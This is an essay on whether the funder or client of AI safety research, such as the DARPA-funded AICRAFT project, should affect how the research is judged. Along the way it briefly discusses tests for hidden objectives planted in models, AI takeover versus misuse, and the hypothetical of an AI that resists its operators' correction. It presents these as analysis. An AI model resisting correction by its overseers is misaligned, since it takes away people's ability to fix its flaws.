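# Whether the Funder or Client of Safety Research Should Affect How Its Value Is Judged

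## The dispute and what is being judged

Safety research is meant to prevent a technology from causing serious harm. People disagree about whether its funder or expected user should affect how they judge it. Some judge the research only by how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, whoever pays for it. Others object to some work because a military pays for it or will use it, and they think a good result does not remove the objection. Scientists argued over military money long before anyone worked on AI safety. In March 2026, a small American project brought the dispute to that field.

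### AICRAFT and the comments below it

The project is AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, funds it, and the company AE Studio runs it. AE Studio advertised for applicants on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish and debate their work. The company wanted people with a testable idea in alignment (making an AI system pursue its intended aims), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) or control (keeping a model from doing damage even if its aims are bad).

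AE Studio would pick six researchers and run a two-week sprint with each. The researcher would put in about four hours and AE Studio's engineers more than sixty. The researcher would then receive a final report and a $1,000 stipend, and AE Studio would recommend promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension. The reasoning was that alignment researchers have more ideas than they have engineering time to test, while the United States has far more machine-learning engineers than alignment researchers, so it makes sense to lend engineers to the researchers. Mike Vaiana of AE Studio added in the comments that the company itself was evaluating the proposals and especially wanted ideas that would otherwise go untested.

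In the advertisement, AE Studio also called AICRAFT the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community, and hoped that successful pilot projects would build the case for much larger government spending. The company argued that the armed forces have their own reason to pay for alignment, because they cannot field a system that pursues hidden objectives or behaves differently once conditions change. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* tells policymakers and investors who associate "safety" with delay that alignment techniques can improve what a system is able to do. It compares sceptics to the military leaders who at first dismissed the designers of the F-16 fighter as naive. Vaiana has also advertised a similar venture by the company, a government-funded call with six places and two-week sprints, organised around six set questions.

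Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist and former staff writer at *Quanta Magazine* who described himself as strongly anti-war, objected below the post. He wrote that militaries are effectively the worst actors both for misuse, meaning harm done by people who use a working system for bad ends, and for building AI that is dangerous by design. He did not think any AI safety forum should welcome such a call, and he compared it to a petrochemical company recruiting for cleaner extraction at an environmental conference. He denied that anyone serious about safety could have alignment to a military's aims as their goal. He also cited US military action in Iran and Venezuela, which he regards as an egregious violation of international law and in which he considers DARPA a participant.

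Vaiana was conciliatory. He recalled once refusing to take part in an experiment that probed a living fly's brain with an electrode, because he could not be sure the fly was not suffering. But he said AICRAFT falls under the defence budget for basic research (research without a specific application in view). Even someone who shared all of Rorvig's values need not oppose the work, unless they wanted to stop all basic research on alignment.

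Another commenter answered more sharply, writing that Rorvig's reasoning replaces "causal modeling" with "moral purity". The commenter argued that the Department of War (the US administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025) will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, and that the systems will be worse aligned if they don't. The commenter added that the department has the budget and the incentive to solve alignment in ways that commercial laboratories currently do not, and called giving AI firm moral principles a wish rather than a technical proposal. The commenter concluded that all that really matters is whether the research, if it succeeds, reduces the probability of catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI.

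"Moral purity" describes only part of what Rorvig wrote. His point about misuse is a causal prediction about what a military will do with a system that obeys, and someone who cares only about outcomes could accept it. His remark about Iran and Venezuela instead concerns joining an institution while it is, in his view, doing wrong, and would be no weaker if AICRAFT made no difference to either conflict. He does not deny that compromised institutions can do useful safety work. In a separate LessWrong thread about Google, he gave AI companies some credit for trying to prevent accidental extinction and called that an important bare minimum, but added that they had much more to answer for.

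The sharper reply also mixes two kinds of claim. The claims that the Pentagon would go ahead regardless and that abstention would leave it with worse systems are predictions, which could be false. The claim that only the effect on catastrophe matters is a moral one, which no prediction can establish. Someone could accept both predictions and still think that a researcher may decline, or accept the moral claim but predict differently and conclude that AICRAFT does harm.

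### Who pays, who uses, and whose aims

The *funder* of research is whoever pays for it. The *client* is the person or organization that the researchers do it for and that expects to use it. The same organization is often both, so people can easily object to the funder when they mean the client, or the reverse.

A private funder can have a military client. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays for its own safety research. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that it had worked proactively to bring its models to the Department of War, for uses including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Research that made Claude follow instructions more dependably would have served the department too, even without DARPA funding. So a researcher who turns down AICRAFT and takes a job at such a laboratory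 changes funders but may still have the military as a client.

The reverse happens when a defence agency pays for work intended for civilian use. AI Forge is a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack that DARPA developed with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much of the basic science at American universities. DARPA's *AI Forge* states the programme's hypothesis that research done before firms compete over it can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. A firm that adopts the results is a client, and it may have nothing to do with defence. Having a civilian co-sponsor does not make the programme civilian, though. NSF's *AI Forge* describes the aim as breakthroughs in AI for national security, and *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge*, which Vaiana posted on LessWrong, welcomes the programme as a step towards getting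 alignment research into government and military applications.

AICRAFT's funder is certain, but its client is less so. Vaiana relied on the fact that basic research has no particular intended user, but AE Studio's own pitch rested on the military's need for systems it can field. Rorvig objected mainly to the prospective client, and Vaiana answered mainly with a fact about the funding. That fact may well be relevant, because money for basic research comes with fewer expectations about use, but it does not establish who will adopt a successful method five years later.

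The word "alignment" can obscure a similar gap. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the field as the study of how to make AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects and with people still in charge. Failure to do this is different from ordinary unreliability. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of military logistics software (CNAS 2026). An imperfect algorithm wastes some effort, whereas a misaligned one keeps working towards the wrong objective and is more likely to work against attempts to correct it. It may also have looked fine in every test because the wrong objective happened to produce the right behaviour there. Military commanders therefore have an obvious reason to want to avoid misalignment.

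But whose intentions the system should follow is a further question. If a commander wants to destroy a village and a targeting system with no hidden objectives does exactly what the commander wants, its alignment hasn't failed. Elsewhere on LessWrong, Rorvig asked why the goal of AI safety is not "moral machines" and argued that alignment to arbitrary values is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The sharper commenter's complaint that this is only a wish is fair as a point about method, since nobody builds a system by wishing, but it doesn't settle whether a perfectly obedient system would be safe in a military's hands.

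### Four judgements

People who argue about AICRAFT, or about any project like it, may be judging any of four things:

1. whether the findings are true and useful;
2. whether the project is worth doing;
3. whether a given person may take part;
4. what taking part says about that person.

Suppose one of the six researchers proposes a test for hidden objectives in language models, the engineers build it, and it catches nine out of ten models in which somebody has planted such an objective. If the experiment was fair, another team that repeats it should get about the same result, regardless of DARPA's funding. A funder with a stake in the answer is a reason to check the result more carefully, but that reason no longer applies once somebody has checked. The client does matter when judging usefulness, because what is useful to one person may not be useful to another. A person commenting on the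 AICRAFT post asked who would own the results (AE Studio, the researcher or the US government) and what stood in the way of publishing them. Even a good test is of no use to outsiders if they aren't allowed to read about it.

Whether the project is worth doing depends on more than its findings. A true result can be too trivial to justify two weeks of an engineering team's time, and testing an idea that fails can still be worthwhile. AE Studio said it wanted high-risk hypotheses and counted proving one wrong quickly as a purpose of the sprint. The project's worth also depends on what else the engineers could have built and what the client will do with the test. The funder matters if its involvement changes any of this, for instance by bringing in more money later or steering the choice of problems.

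Whether someone may take part in a project depends partly on facts about that person. Two researchers could have proposed the same test, for example, when only one of them had promised her colleagues never to work for the armed forces. The findings and the value of the project would be the same, but only she would break her word by signing up. Vaiana's story about the fly is also about taking part. He would not do the experiment himself, but nothing in the story implies that the laboratory had to stop it or that its data were bad. But he went on to argue about whether AICRAFT should happen at all, and Rorvig had not quite said that it should not. Rorvig had said that a safety forum should not welcome the call. That is a question about taking part too, though for a community rather than one researcher, since a forum that carries an advertisement helps a little with the recruiting.

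How we should judge someone for taking part depends on what they knew and why they did it. One researcher reads the terms, asks who may use the test, and joins because she thinks it will prevent accidents. Another joins for the DARPA contact and asks nothing. They do the same work for the same $1,000, so if the work is wrong, both have done wrong, but few people would think equally well of them. Both sides on LessWrong made judgements like this while arguing about something else. The commenter who accused objectors of optimising for the feeling of clean hands was describing their motives, and a person with vain motives can still be right to refuse. Rorvig suggested that AE Studio's post was at worst deceptive about the risk of misuse. If true, that would count against whoever wrote the post, but it would not change the quality of the six sprints.

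The answers can differ without contradiction. A pacifist who refuses to serve as an army medic can still believe that army medics save lives, that armies should have them, and that the medics are decent people. Similarly, a researcher can believe that the test for hidden objectives works, that DARPA is right to fund it, that she herself must not work on it, and that the colleague who took the position is no worse a person for doing so.

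### Consequences and constraints

Moral philosophers disagree about what could make the funder matter. According to consequentialism, whether an act is right depends only on its consequences, and in the usual version on how its expected consequences compare with those of the alternatives. A consequentialist can object to DARPA's money only if taking it makes something go worse. Other philosophers believe in moral constraints, which forbid certain kinds of act even when the forbidden act would have the better outcome. The standard example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think she must not, even though more people would survive. A constraint need not be absolute, and many who accept constraints think that preventing a large enough harm can override them. Someone who believes in constraints would also need a separate argument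 to show that taking military money violates one.

The sharper commenter proposed judging research by how much it changes the probability of a catastrophe. This *risk criterion* is narrower than consequentialism. An ordinary consequentialist would also count the people who die because better-aligned weapons made a small war easier to fight, even if that war came nowhere near a catastrophe in the commenter's sense. Rorvig could therefore reject the risk criterion and remain a consequentialist.

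Consequentialists can also separate the right act from the character they want people to have. Suppose taking the AICRAFT stipend has the best expected consequences. A consequentialist could say so and still want researchers to be reluctant to take military money in general, because researchers sometimes misjudge clients, and those who feel no reluctance will take the money even then.

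## Judging research by its effect on the risk of catastrophe

The commenter who defended AICRAFT wanted people to ask one question about research: if it succeeds, does it make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely? A yes doesn't establish that the research lowers the risk. The research may fail, nobody may adopt the results, or the client may do something dangerous with them. A formula keeps these possibilities apart:

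net reduction = c × (p × a × r − h)

The net reduction is how far the project lowers the probability of a catastrophe. A negative result means that the project raises it. The letters stand for the following:

- *p* is the chance that the research succeeds;
- *a* is the chance that, if it succeeds, the AI systems that matter adopt it;
- *r* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe if they do;
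- *h* is the expected rise in that probability by other routes, for instance because the client builds something dangerous sooner;
- *c* is the share of the work that would not happen otherwise.

The product p × a × r is the expected benefit. The formula subtracts h separately because some of the harm can occur even if the project fails, such as when it trains a client's engineers. The factor c is outside the brackets because if somebody else would have done the work anyway, the same benefit and harm would have followed. A low c therefore shrinks the result without changing its sign. By this criterion, someone whom the project could easily replace makes little difference by joining it, whether the project is good or bad.

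### One test, two clients

Suppose a team can either use a foundation's money to develop the test for hidden objectives for civilian AI companies, or develop it for a military client. The numbers below are invented and leave out c.

| | Foundation as funder | Military client |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| r | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected benefit (p × a × r) | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
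| h | 0.000002 | 0.00005 |
| Net reduction | +0.000018 | −0.00001 |

The test is equally likely to work in both cases, and equally useful once it is used on the systems that matter. Adoption is twice as likely with the military client, perhaps because it can order its contractors to use the test. But the client can also do more harm, for instance by handing decisions to systems its commanders didn't previously trust. The expected benefit doubles, while h becomes twenty-five times as large. As a result, the project lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 in a million with the foundation but raises it by 10 in a million with the military client.

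These probabilities are small, but the catastrophe would be very large. If it killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, lowering its probability by 18 in a million would save 144,000 lives in expectation.

The formula has no term for the funder, but the sign of the result changes with the funder because a and h do. If the foundation published the test and the same armed forces used it in the same way, the military's numbers would belong in the foundation's column too. If h for the military client were below 0.00004, the military project would lower the risk, and if h were below 0.000022, it would lower it more than the foundation's project would. So two people who care only about catastrophe can disagree about whether to work for a military because they disagree about h.

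The answer to the commenter's question is the same for both columns. The test reduces the risk if it succeeds, because r is positive in each. The question assumes success and so leaves out p, which makes a project with one chance in ten of succeeding look as good as a project with one chance in ten thousand. It leaves out c because it doesn't cover whether the work would happen anyway. It also leaves out h, unless "reduce" covers everything that follows from success, and even then it omits the harm that a failed project does.

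The commenter did address the missing terms, though. If the Pentagon will build AI systems regardless, much of the danger from those systems doesn't belong in h, which counts only the danger the research adds. The commenter's claim that those systems will be worse aligned if alignment researchers stay away is effectively a claim that c is high. Rorvig's warning about misuse is mostly a claim that h is large, and the size of h depends on what the client can do with a system that works. Neither of them tried to estimate these terms numerically.

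### What the funder's name reveals

A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming. But someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. Philosophers of science say that the air pressure *screens off* the barometer from the storm. In general, B screens off A from C if the probability of C given both A and B is the same as given B alone.

A research project's method, terms and uses can screen off its funder in the same way. The method is what the researchers will do. The terms cover who owns the results, whether the researchers may publish them, and who can redirect the work. The uses are what people will do with the results, including people the researchers never meet. If two projects match in all three, they have the same p, a, r and h, so learning that DARPA pays for one and a charity for the other shouldn't change anyone's estimate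 of the risk.

At the start of a project, nobody knows all the terms of the contract or who will use the results. People who read the AICRAFT advertisement knew that DARPA was paying, but one of them had to ask who would own the results. Until such details are known, it is reasonable to guess from the funder. A defence research agency is more likely than a cancer charity to want military applications, so its name is evidence about who will adopt a method and what they will do with it. The name should count for less as the details become known. If the contract lets the researchers publish everything and the first users are civilian laboratories, a critic who relied on DARPA's name should worry less. If a critic's objection would stay just as strong whatever the details were, it probably isn't a prediction about risk.

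Some uncertainty will usually remain, because a contract may last a year or two while a published method stays available for good. The funder's past behaviour is one of the better clues to what it will do later. The funder's name can also have effects. Suppose young researchers see DARPA's project on LessWrong, conclude that military work is respectable, and build weapons they would otherwise have avoided. The name has then helped to cause that harm, so the harm belongs in h.

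### Bostrom's two ideas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the reasoning behind the risk criterion. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he argued that for risk-neutral totalist utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Existential risks threaten to end intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently ruin its prospects. Totalist utilitarians want the greatest total wellbeing, counting everyone who will ever live. Those who are risk-neutral value a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people as much as saving one person for certain. For someone with these views, a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs almost anything else, because the future could contain so many people.

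Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb he called *maxipok*: when pursuing the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Neither the argument about priorities nor maxipok goes as far as the commenter's claim that nothing else really matters. The first is for people with a particular moral theory, and maxipok applies only to the pursuit of the impartial good. The researcher who promised her colleagues never to work for the armed forces could accept maxipok and still keep her promise.

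His other idea is *differential technological development*, which means trying to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. If people will eventually build most of what they can build, one researcher is unlikely to prevent a dangerous technology, but may be able to help a defence arrive before it. A vaccine that is ready a year before somebody releases an engineered virus could save millions of people, far more than if it were ready a year after. The commenter appealed to this idea by name, arguing that competition keeps capabilities advancing, so when alignment researchers withdraw, only alignment slows down.

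That argument works only if the project speeds up alignment more than it speeds up the dangers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI systems taking over AI development, gives two reasons for doubt. Safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, and some capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, serve both attack and defence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability. Safety researchers then have less time to study systems at that level before more capable ones replace them, which lowers expected safety progress at every level. A military project could therefore produce a useful alignment method and still leave safety further behind if it also made a rival country hurry. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives arms races of a related kind,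 in which new military technologies might give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, as an example of how technology could destabilise civilisation.

### Published attempts to rate research

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) scored ten areas of AI research out of ten for how much new work in them would help to prevent risks comparable to human extinction. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective". Interpretability and research on holding the makers of machine-learning systems accountable each got 8, while making systems robust to unfamiliar conditions and teaching them their users' preferences each got 1.

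His reasons often correspond to terms in the formula. He thought robustness research would never lack support because companies need robust systems in order to sell them, which is a point about c. He also scored each area for neglect, giving interpretability 8 for 2015, 6 for 2020 and a forecast of 2 for 2030. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems to deal with one another, only 2 for helpfulness because he expected its main use to be helping companies run fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. He based this judgement on the likely clients, without mentioning who pays for the research.

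Critch's case for his favourite research areas depended on adoption. A government can hardly require companies to do something that appears impossible, but if researchers have already published a method, companies will find it harder to claim that nobody can meet the requirement. Research can therefore make stricter requirements possible even if no company wanted the research. Critch also doubted that alignment in the narrow sense was enough, because most of the work was about one AI system serving one person or institution, while the world contains many of both. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger had already discussed how each of 29 research directions might raise existential risk as well as lower it.

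*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) separates more of the terms. It defines a problem's importance as "the amount of risk reduced, assuming substantial progress", and treats neglectedness and tractability as separate reasons to work on it. Importance in this sense is close to r, tractability to p, and neglectedness to c.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also worry that safety research can make AI systems more capable in general, which they call a capabilities externality. More accurate image classifiers, for instance, also tended to be better at noticing unusual images, so someone could report progress on anomaly detection just by building a better classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure the effect on both safety and general capabilities, and to show that safety improved more than it would have by default. They take the idea of improving safety differentially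 from Bostrom. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that it is hard to tell in advance which safety benchmarks will simply track general capabilities, and recommends that new benchmarks report the correlation. Otherwise, a client that wants more capable systems could fund that work as safety research.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the X-Risk Sheet, a fifteen-item questionnaire for individual papers. One item concerns whether the approach trades off against capability or economic usefulness, which affects whether companies will adopt it. They filled in the sheet for a paper on adversarial training, which makes models robust by training them on inputs altered to fool them. The method lowered accuracy on ordinary images and cost more to run, and they noted that most image classifiers in use did without it.

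Another item, about h, has researchers name a way their work hastens general capabilities or existential risks. In the sheet for a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, the researchers answered that they had made text generation with the language model GPT-2 faster. They also claim that giving agents an artificial conscience would reduce the risk from weaponised AI, but admit that someone could remove the safeguard. How likely that is depends heavily on the client, but none of the fifteen items covers who the client or funder is.

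In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 respondents rate a much longer list of 105 research areas on a scale from 1 to 5, with each respondent rating only areas they knew. Importance was how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Tractability was how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average scores for importance and tractability to get its "promise", with a maximum of 25.

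The importance question assumes that somebody has solved the problems and implemented the solutions, so it doesn't measure the chance of either. Tractability adds something like p, but nothing in the score represents a, h or c. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, with 20.22. They would get the same score whether a regulator or a weapons programme commissioned them. The exact figure doesn't mean much, because only three people rated that area on each scale.

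In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries had discussed, but did not score them. They emphasised adoption, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. For AI-generated sexual abuse images, they considered the science comparatively mature and saw standardisation and adoption as the main constraint. If the same is true of other safety problems, a client that can require its suppliers to use a method adds considerable value, and a military often has that power.

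Bengio and colleagues also looked for research that competitors can share with little downside, and compared such sharing to Boeing and Airbus's cooperation on aviation safety. In the formula's terms, this research has a small h. Their examples include verification methods and risk evaluations. A researcher who wants the armed forces to have safer systems, but is unsure what else they would do with her work, has a reason to start with this kind of research.

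### Guesses with an unknown sign

Someone could agree that these are the right terms and still think the formula useless, because nobody knows what numbers to put in. For example, estimates of the overall risk that r is supposed to reduce differ widely. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues wrote up in 2023, asked 89 superforecasters (people with good records at predicting world events) and 80 specialists to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters said 0.38% and the specialists 3%, according to *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a post presenting a calculator for people choosing a career. The r of 0.001 in the example above would be a thirtieth of the specialists' figure but more than a quarter of the superforecasters' figure, which is a lot to expect from one test.

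The other inputs are no more certain. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* uses a 1% chance of a 1% reduction in risk for its low estimate and a 50% chance of a 5% reduction for its median one. Combined with other assumptions about the future and the size of the field, these give an expected benefit per researcher of 830 years of life in the low case and 5 million in the median case. A reader of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to the common shortcut of dividing the whole field's benefit by the number of researchers. One more researcher probably adds less than the average, so the shortcut overstates c.

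Not knowing whether research raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe is worse than not knowing by how much. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that safety research makes AI do more of what people want, which makes them more likely to deploy it. If safety failures come in degrees, more research still helps, because a somewhat safer system fails somewhat less badly. But if a system is either safe or disastrous, and making it safe is very hard, research that makes it seem ready without making it safe brings the disaster closer.

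The inputs also depend on one another. One reader of *How much does work in AI safety help the world?*, a post about an earlier calculator, pointed out that the calculator treated two inputs as independent although they were strongly correlated and could vary by orders of magnitude. With a military client, a and h probably rise together, because armed forces that adopt a method widely can also do more with it. Combining a high a from an optimist with a low h from someone who expects little adoption would therefore give a favourable estimate that neither of them believes.

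A defender of the criterion can reply that people make these guesses whether or not they write down numbers. Rorvig was guessing about h when he predicted misuse, and AE Studio was guessing about a when it predicted that the armed forces would want alignment. Writing the guesses down at least shows which ones matter. In the military column, an h of 0.00001 gives a net reduction of 0.00003, while an h of 0.0001 gives a net increase of 0.00006. Asking the client what it wants the test for is therefore more useful than arguing over whether p is 0.1 or 0.12. Some disagreements also don't affect the sign. If the superforecasters are right that the overall risk is an eighth of what the specialists think, r and h may both shrink by about the same factor.

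This reply is convincing when one guess is much more plausible than the others and someone can investigate it further. It is much weaker when h could be anywhere from a hundred times smaller than the expected benefit to a hundred times larger, and no available evidence narrows the range. A strict consequentialist would average over the possibilities and act on the result, but with so little evidence, the average mostly reflects that person's habits of guessing. A researcher who then turns down the work for some other reason isn't going against the evidence about risk, because that evidence doesn't favour either choice.

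### People killed in ordinary wars

Judging research by its effect on the risk of catastrophe leaves out deaths in wars too small to count as catastrophes, and those deaths are a large part of why people worry about military clients.

How much this standard leaves out depends on how catastrophe is defined. O'Brien and colleagues asked about harms of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of over 200 experts, gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts put the chance of such an outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 AI risks they considered. Critch was concerned with risks comparable to extinction. A war in which AI targeting led to 50,000 deaths would exceed the 100-death threshold but fall well short of a million deaths or extinction.

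Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that people should judge each effort on its merits instead of giving priority to preventing catastrophes from future systems. By that standard, a death caused by a targeting system that works as intended matters as much as one caused by a system that goes out of control.

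The usual answer is that counting the smaller harms would rarely change the decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that h in the military column were 0.00002. The project would then reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.00002, which would save 160,000 lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. If the project also made a war that would kill 20,000 people one percentage point more likely, the expected loss would be 200 lives, and the project would still look clearly worthwhile.

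But that answer holds only if the guess about catastrophe is roughly right. If the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, the project saves 160 lives in expectation and causes 200 deaths. An error that large is quite possible, since published estimates of a researcher's impact differ by a factor of 6,000. The 200 deaths are also a guess, but probably a more reliable one, because people have far more experience of wars than of human extinction.

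The simplest way to fix the risk criterion is to subtract the expected deaths from ordinary wars as well, which brings it closer to ordinary consequentialism. That would answer the part of Rorvig's objection that was about misuse, but it would not satisfy someone who believes in a constraint against helping to kill those 200 people.

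## What the client can do with safety research

In the invented example, the military client's h was twenty-five times the foundation's. Whether a real client's h is that large depends on what a safety result lets the client do that it couldn't do before. The client might get a system to carry out harmful orders more reliably, start using systems it had thought too unreliable, or accept a researcher's test in place of a stricter one. Any of these can happen even if the research is sound and the researchers mean well.

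### Obedience

In a 2024 LessWrong post, Critch argued that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, including advances in safety and alignment. If an AI obeys its user, the user can ask it to help build a dangerous AI. If developers can see what goes on inside their models, they can build the next ones faster. A truthful AI will also give true answers to someone who is building something dangerous. Critch therefore wanted more researchers to form a social model, meaning an explicit account of who will receive their ideas and how those people will use them. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws a similar lesson from engineers who study accidents. They hold that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because the hazards also depend on where people use it and on the institutions that run it.

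One reader replied to Critch that more obedience can still help in expectation, because although an obedient AI could destroy the world, it might be much more likely that an AI does so because nobody managed to specify what they wanted. If the chance of that kind of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of one through misuse is 1%, a method that cuts the first risk by a tenth and raises the second by half lowers the total from 11% to 10.5%. If the starting risks were reversed, the same method would raise the total from 11% to 15.9%. So the reply is right if loss of control is the main danger, and someone who believes that can work on obedience without tracing every use. But the reply is about the average client, and obedient AI could be good for the world on average and still be bad in the hands of a particular government.

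*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. People could use an aligned AGI to take power, but they would struggle to do so with a misaligned one, because a plan with many steps fails if the system doesn't stick to it. Better alignment therefore tends to lower the risk of a takeover by AI and raise the risk of a takeover by whoever controls the AI.

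Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that this is true by definition. It depends partly on the alignment target, which is the group whose goals the system is supposed to share. If the target is one government, the system may give everyone else's interests no weight, which would not happen if the target were everyone whose interests matter morally. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not dependable enough to help a dictator seize it. Worse, partial alignment might hardly reduce the risk of an AI takeover but still be enough for a single catastrophic misuse.

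They also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match its target's goals now, from dynamic alignment, where they keep matching as the target's goals change. Dynamic alignment allows more misuse because the people in charge can change their minds and the system will follow. Under the AI Forge guide that NSF and DARPA issued to university researchers, researchers are to supply evidence that a model adheres to "operator intent", and the finished model should behave predictably when that intent shifts, which is close to dynamic alignment. The model should also recognise when it is uncertain and ask for guidance if the stakes are high. That would prevent many accidents, but the operator could still give a terrible answer.

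Some safety techniques are easier to misuse than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones the raters prefer. In representation engineering, developers alter a model's internal activity so that the model becomes, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power. Developers can also use both techniques to push a model in the opposite direction and overwrite its earlier training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some influential techniques probably raise the chance of catastrophic misuse if they work as intended, although they call the question speculative. They are more hopeful about robustness research, because it doesn't aim to change what the system pursues and could stop users from tricking a model into doing harm.

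Robustness looks less harmless when the client designs the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a malevolent government could control the designers. An army with bad aims would benefit from a targeting system that the enemy can't confuse.

Rorvig wanted machines with firm moral principles instead. A reader of Critch's post similarly suggested that researchers align AI with human flourishing rather than with whatever its users want. Critch shared the aim but answered that, without a social model, nobody can tell whether a purely technical field will serve it. One reason is that a client with full access to an AI model can train its principles away, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that a tiny amount of further training can do this cheaply in current models. They suggest that an AGI with a goal of resisting misuse might succeed. But an AI that can resist a bad client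 can probably also resist a good one trying to correct a flaw in it.

Some researchers would not want a system to resist orders in that way. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity, so what an aligned system does depends heavily on who decides what is reasonable. If a system refused an order to destroy a village, Rorvig would think it was working properly, but the commander who gave the order would probably report it as faulty.

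### Deployment

AE Studio hoped that the armed forces would pay for alignment because they need dependable systems. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) gives this some support. Intense competition for customers makes it hard for AI companies to divert staff and computing power to alignment, and CNAS expects lack of trust to replace lack of ability as the main limit on military use. The AI Forge guide likewise describes its research problems as underfunded because they have no immediate commercial payoff. A defence agency that needs the results could fund work that companies neglect.

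If the work succeeds, though, the agency will use AI more. CNAS explains that organisations currently restrict what their AI systems can access and do. A planning system would be more useful if it were connected to command systems, and a cyber operations system would be more effective with direct internet access. Confidence in alignment would remove one reason for these restrictions. The AI Forge guide presents this as an advantage, promising that transparency about a system's components will allow deployment at scale "with both speed and confidence".

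David Krueger, who wrote the survey of 29 research directions with Critch, regards partial success as especially dangerous and calls it the "ditch of danger" in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. The owner gets the benefit while everyone shares the risk. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, but the owner's chance of dying is only one in a million.

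The same thing can happen with ordinary failures. Suppose an army asks an AI system to recommend targets 1,000 times a year, and one recommendation in 100 is a fatal mistake that nobody catches. That makes ten mistakes a year. Safety researchers then halve the failure rate to one in 200, and the army trusts the system enough to use it 3,000 times a year. The research worked as promised, but the total rose to 15 mistakes a year. Halving the failure rate reduces the total only if use less than doubles.

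Whether those 15 mistakes are a bad result depends on what the army would otherwise have done in the other 2,000 cases. If human analysts would have chosen those targets and made a fatal mistake one time in fifty, they would have added 40 mistakes to the system's original ten, so the research reduces the total from 50 to 15. If the army would not have attacked those targets at all, the research leads to five more mistakes and 1,995 more recommendations that work as intended. Someone who thinks the war is unjust will worry more about those 1,995 recommendations than about the five mistakes.

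Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, make a parallel argument about whole wars. If machines replace soldiers, a government that starts a war loses fewer of its own people and faces less political backlash. Wars may then become less deadly but more frequent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. They still expect the danger to grow as the weapons improve, so better machine learning can't remove it. Their evidence is mostly historical analogy, such as cases where dominance in a new military technology led to more small conflicts and terrorism. The prediction is plausible, but the record of autonomous weapons is too short to test it.

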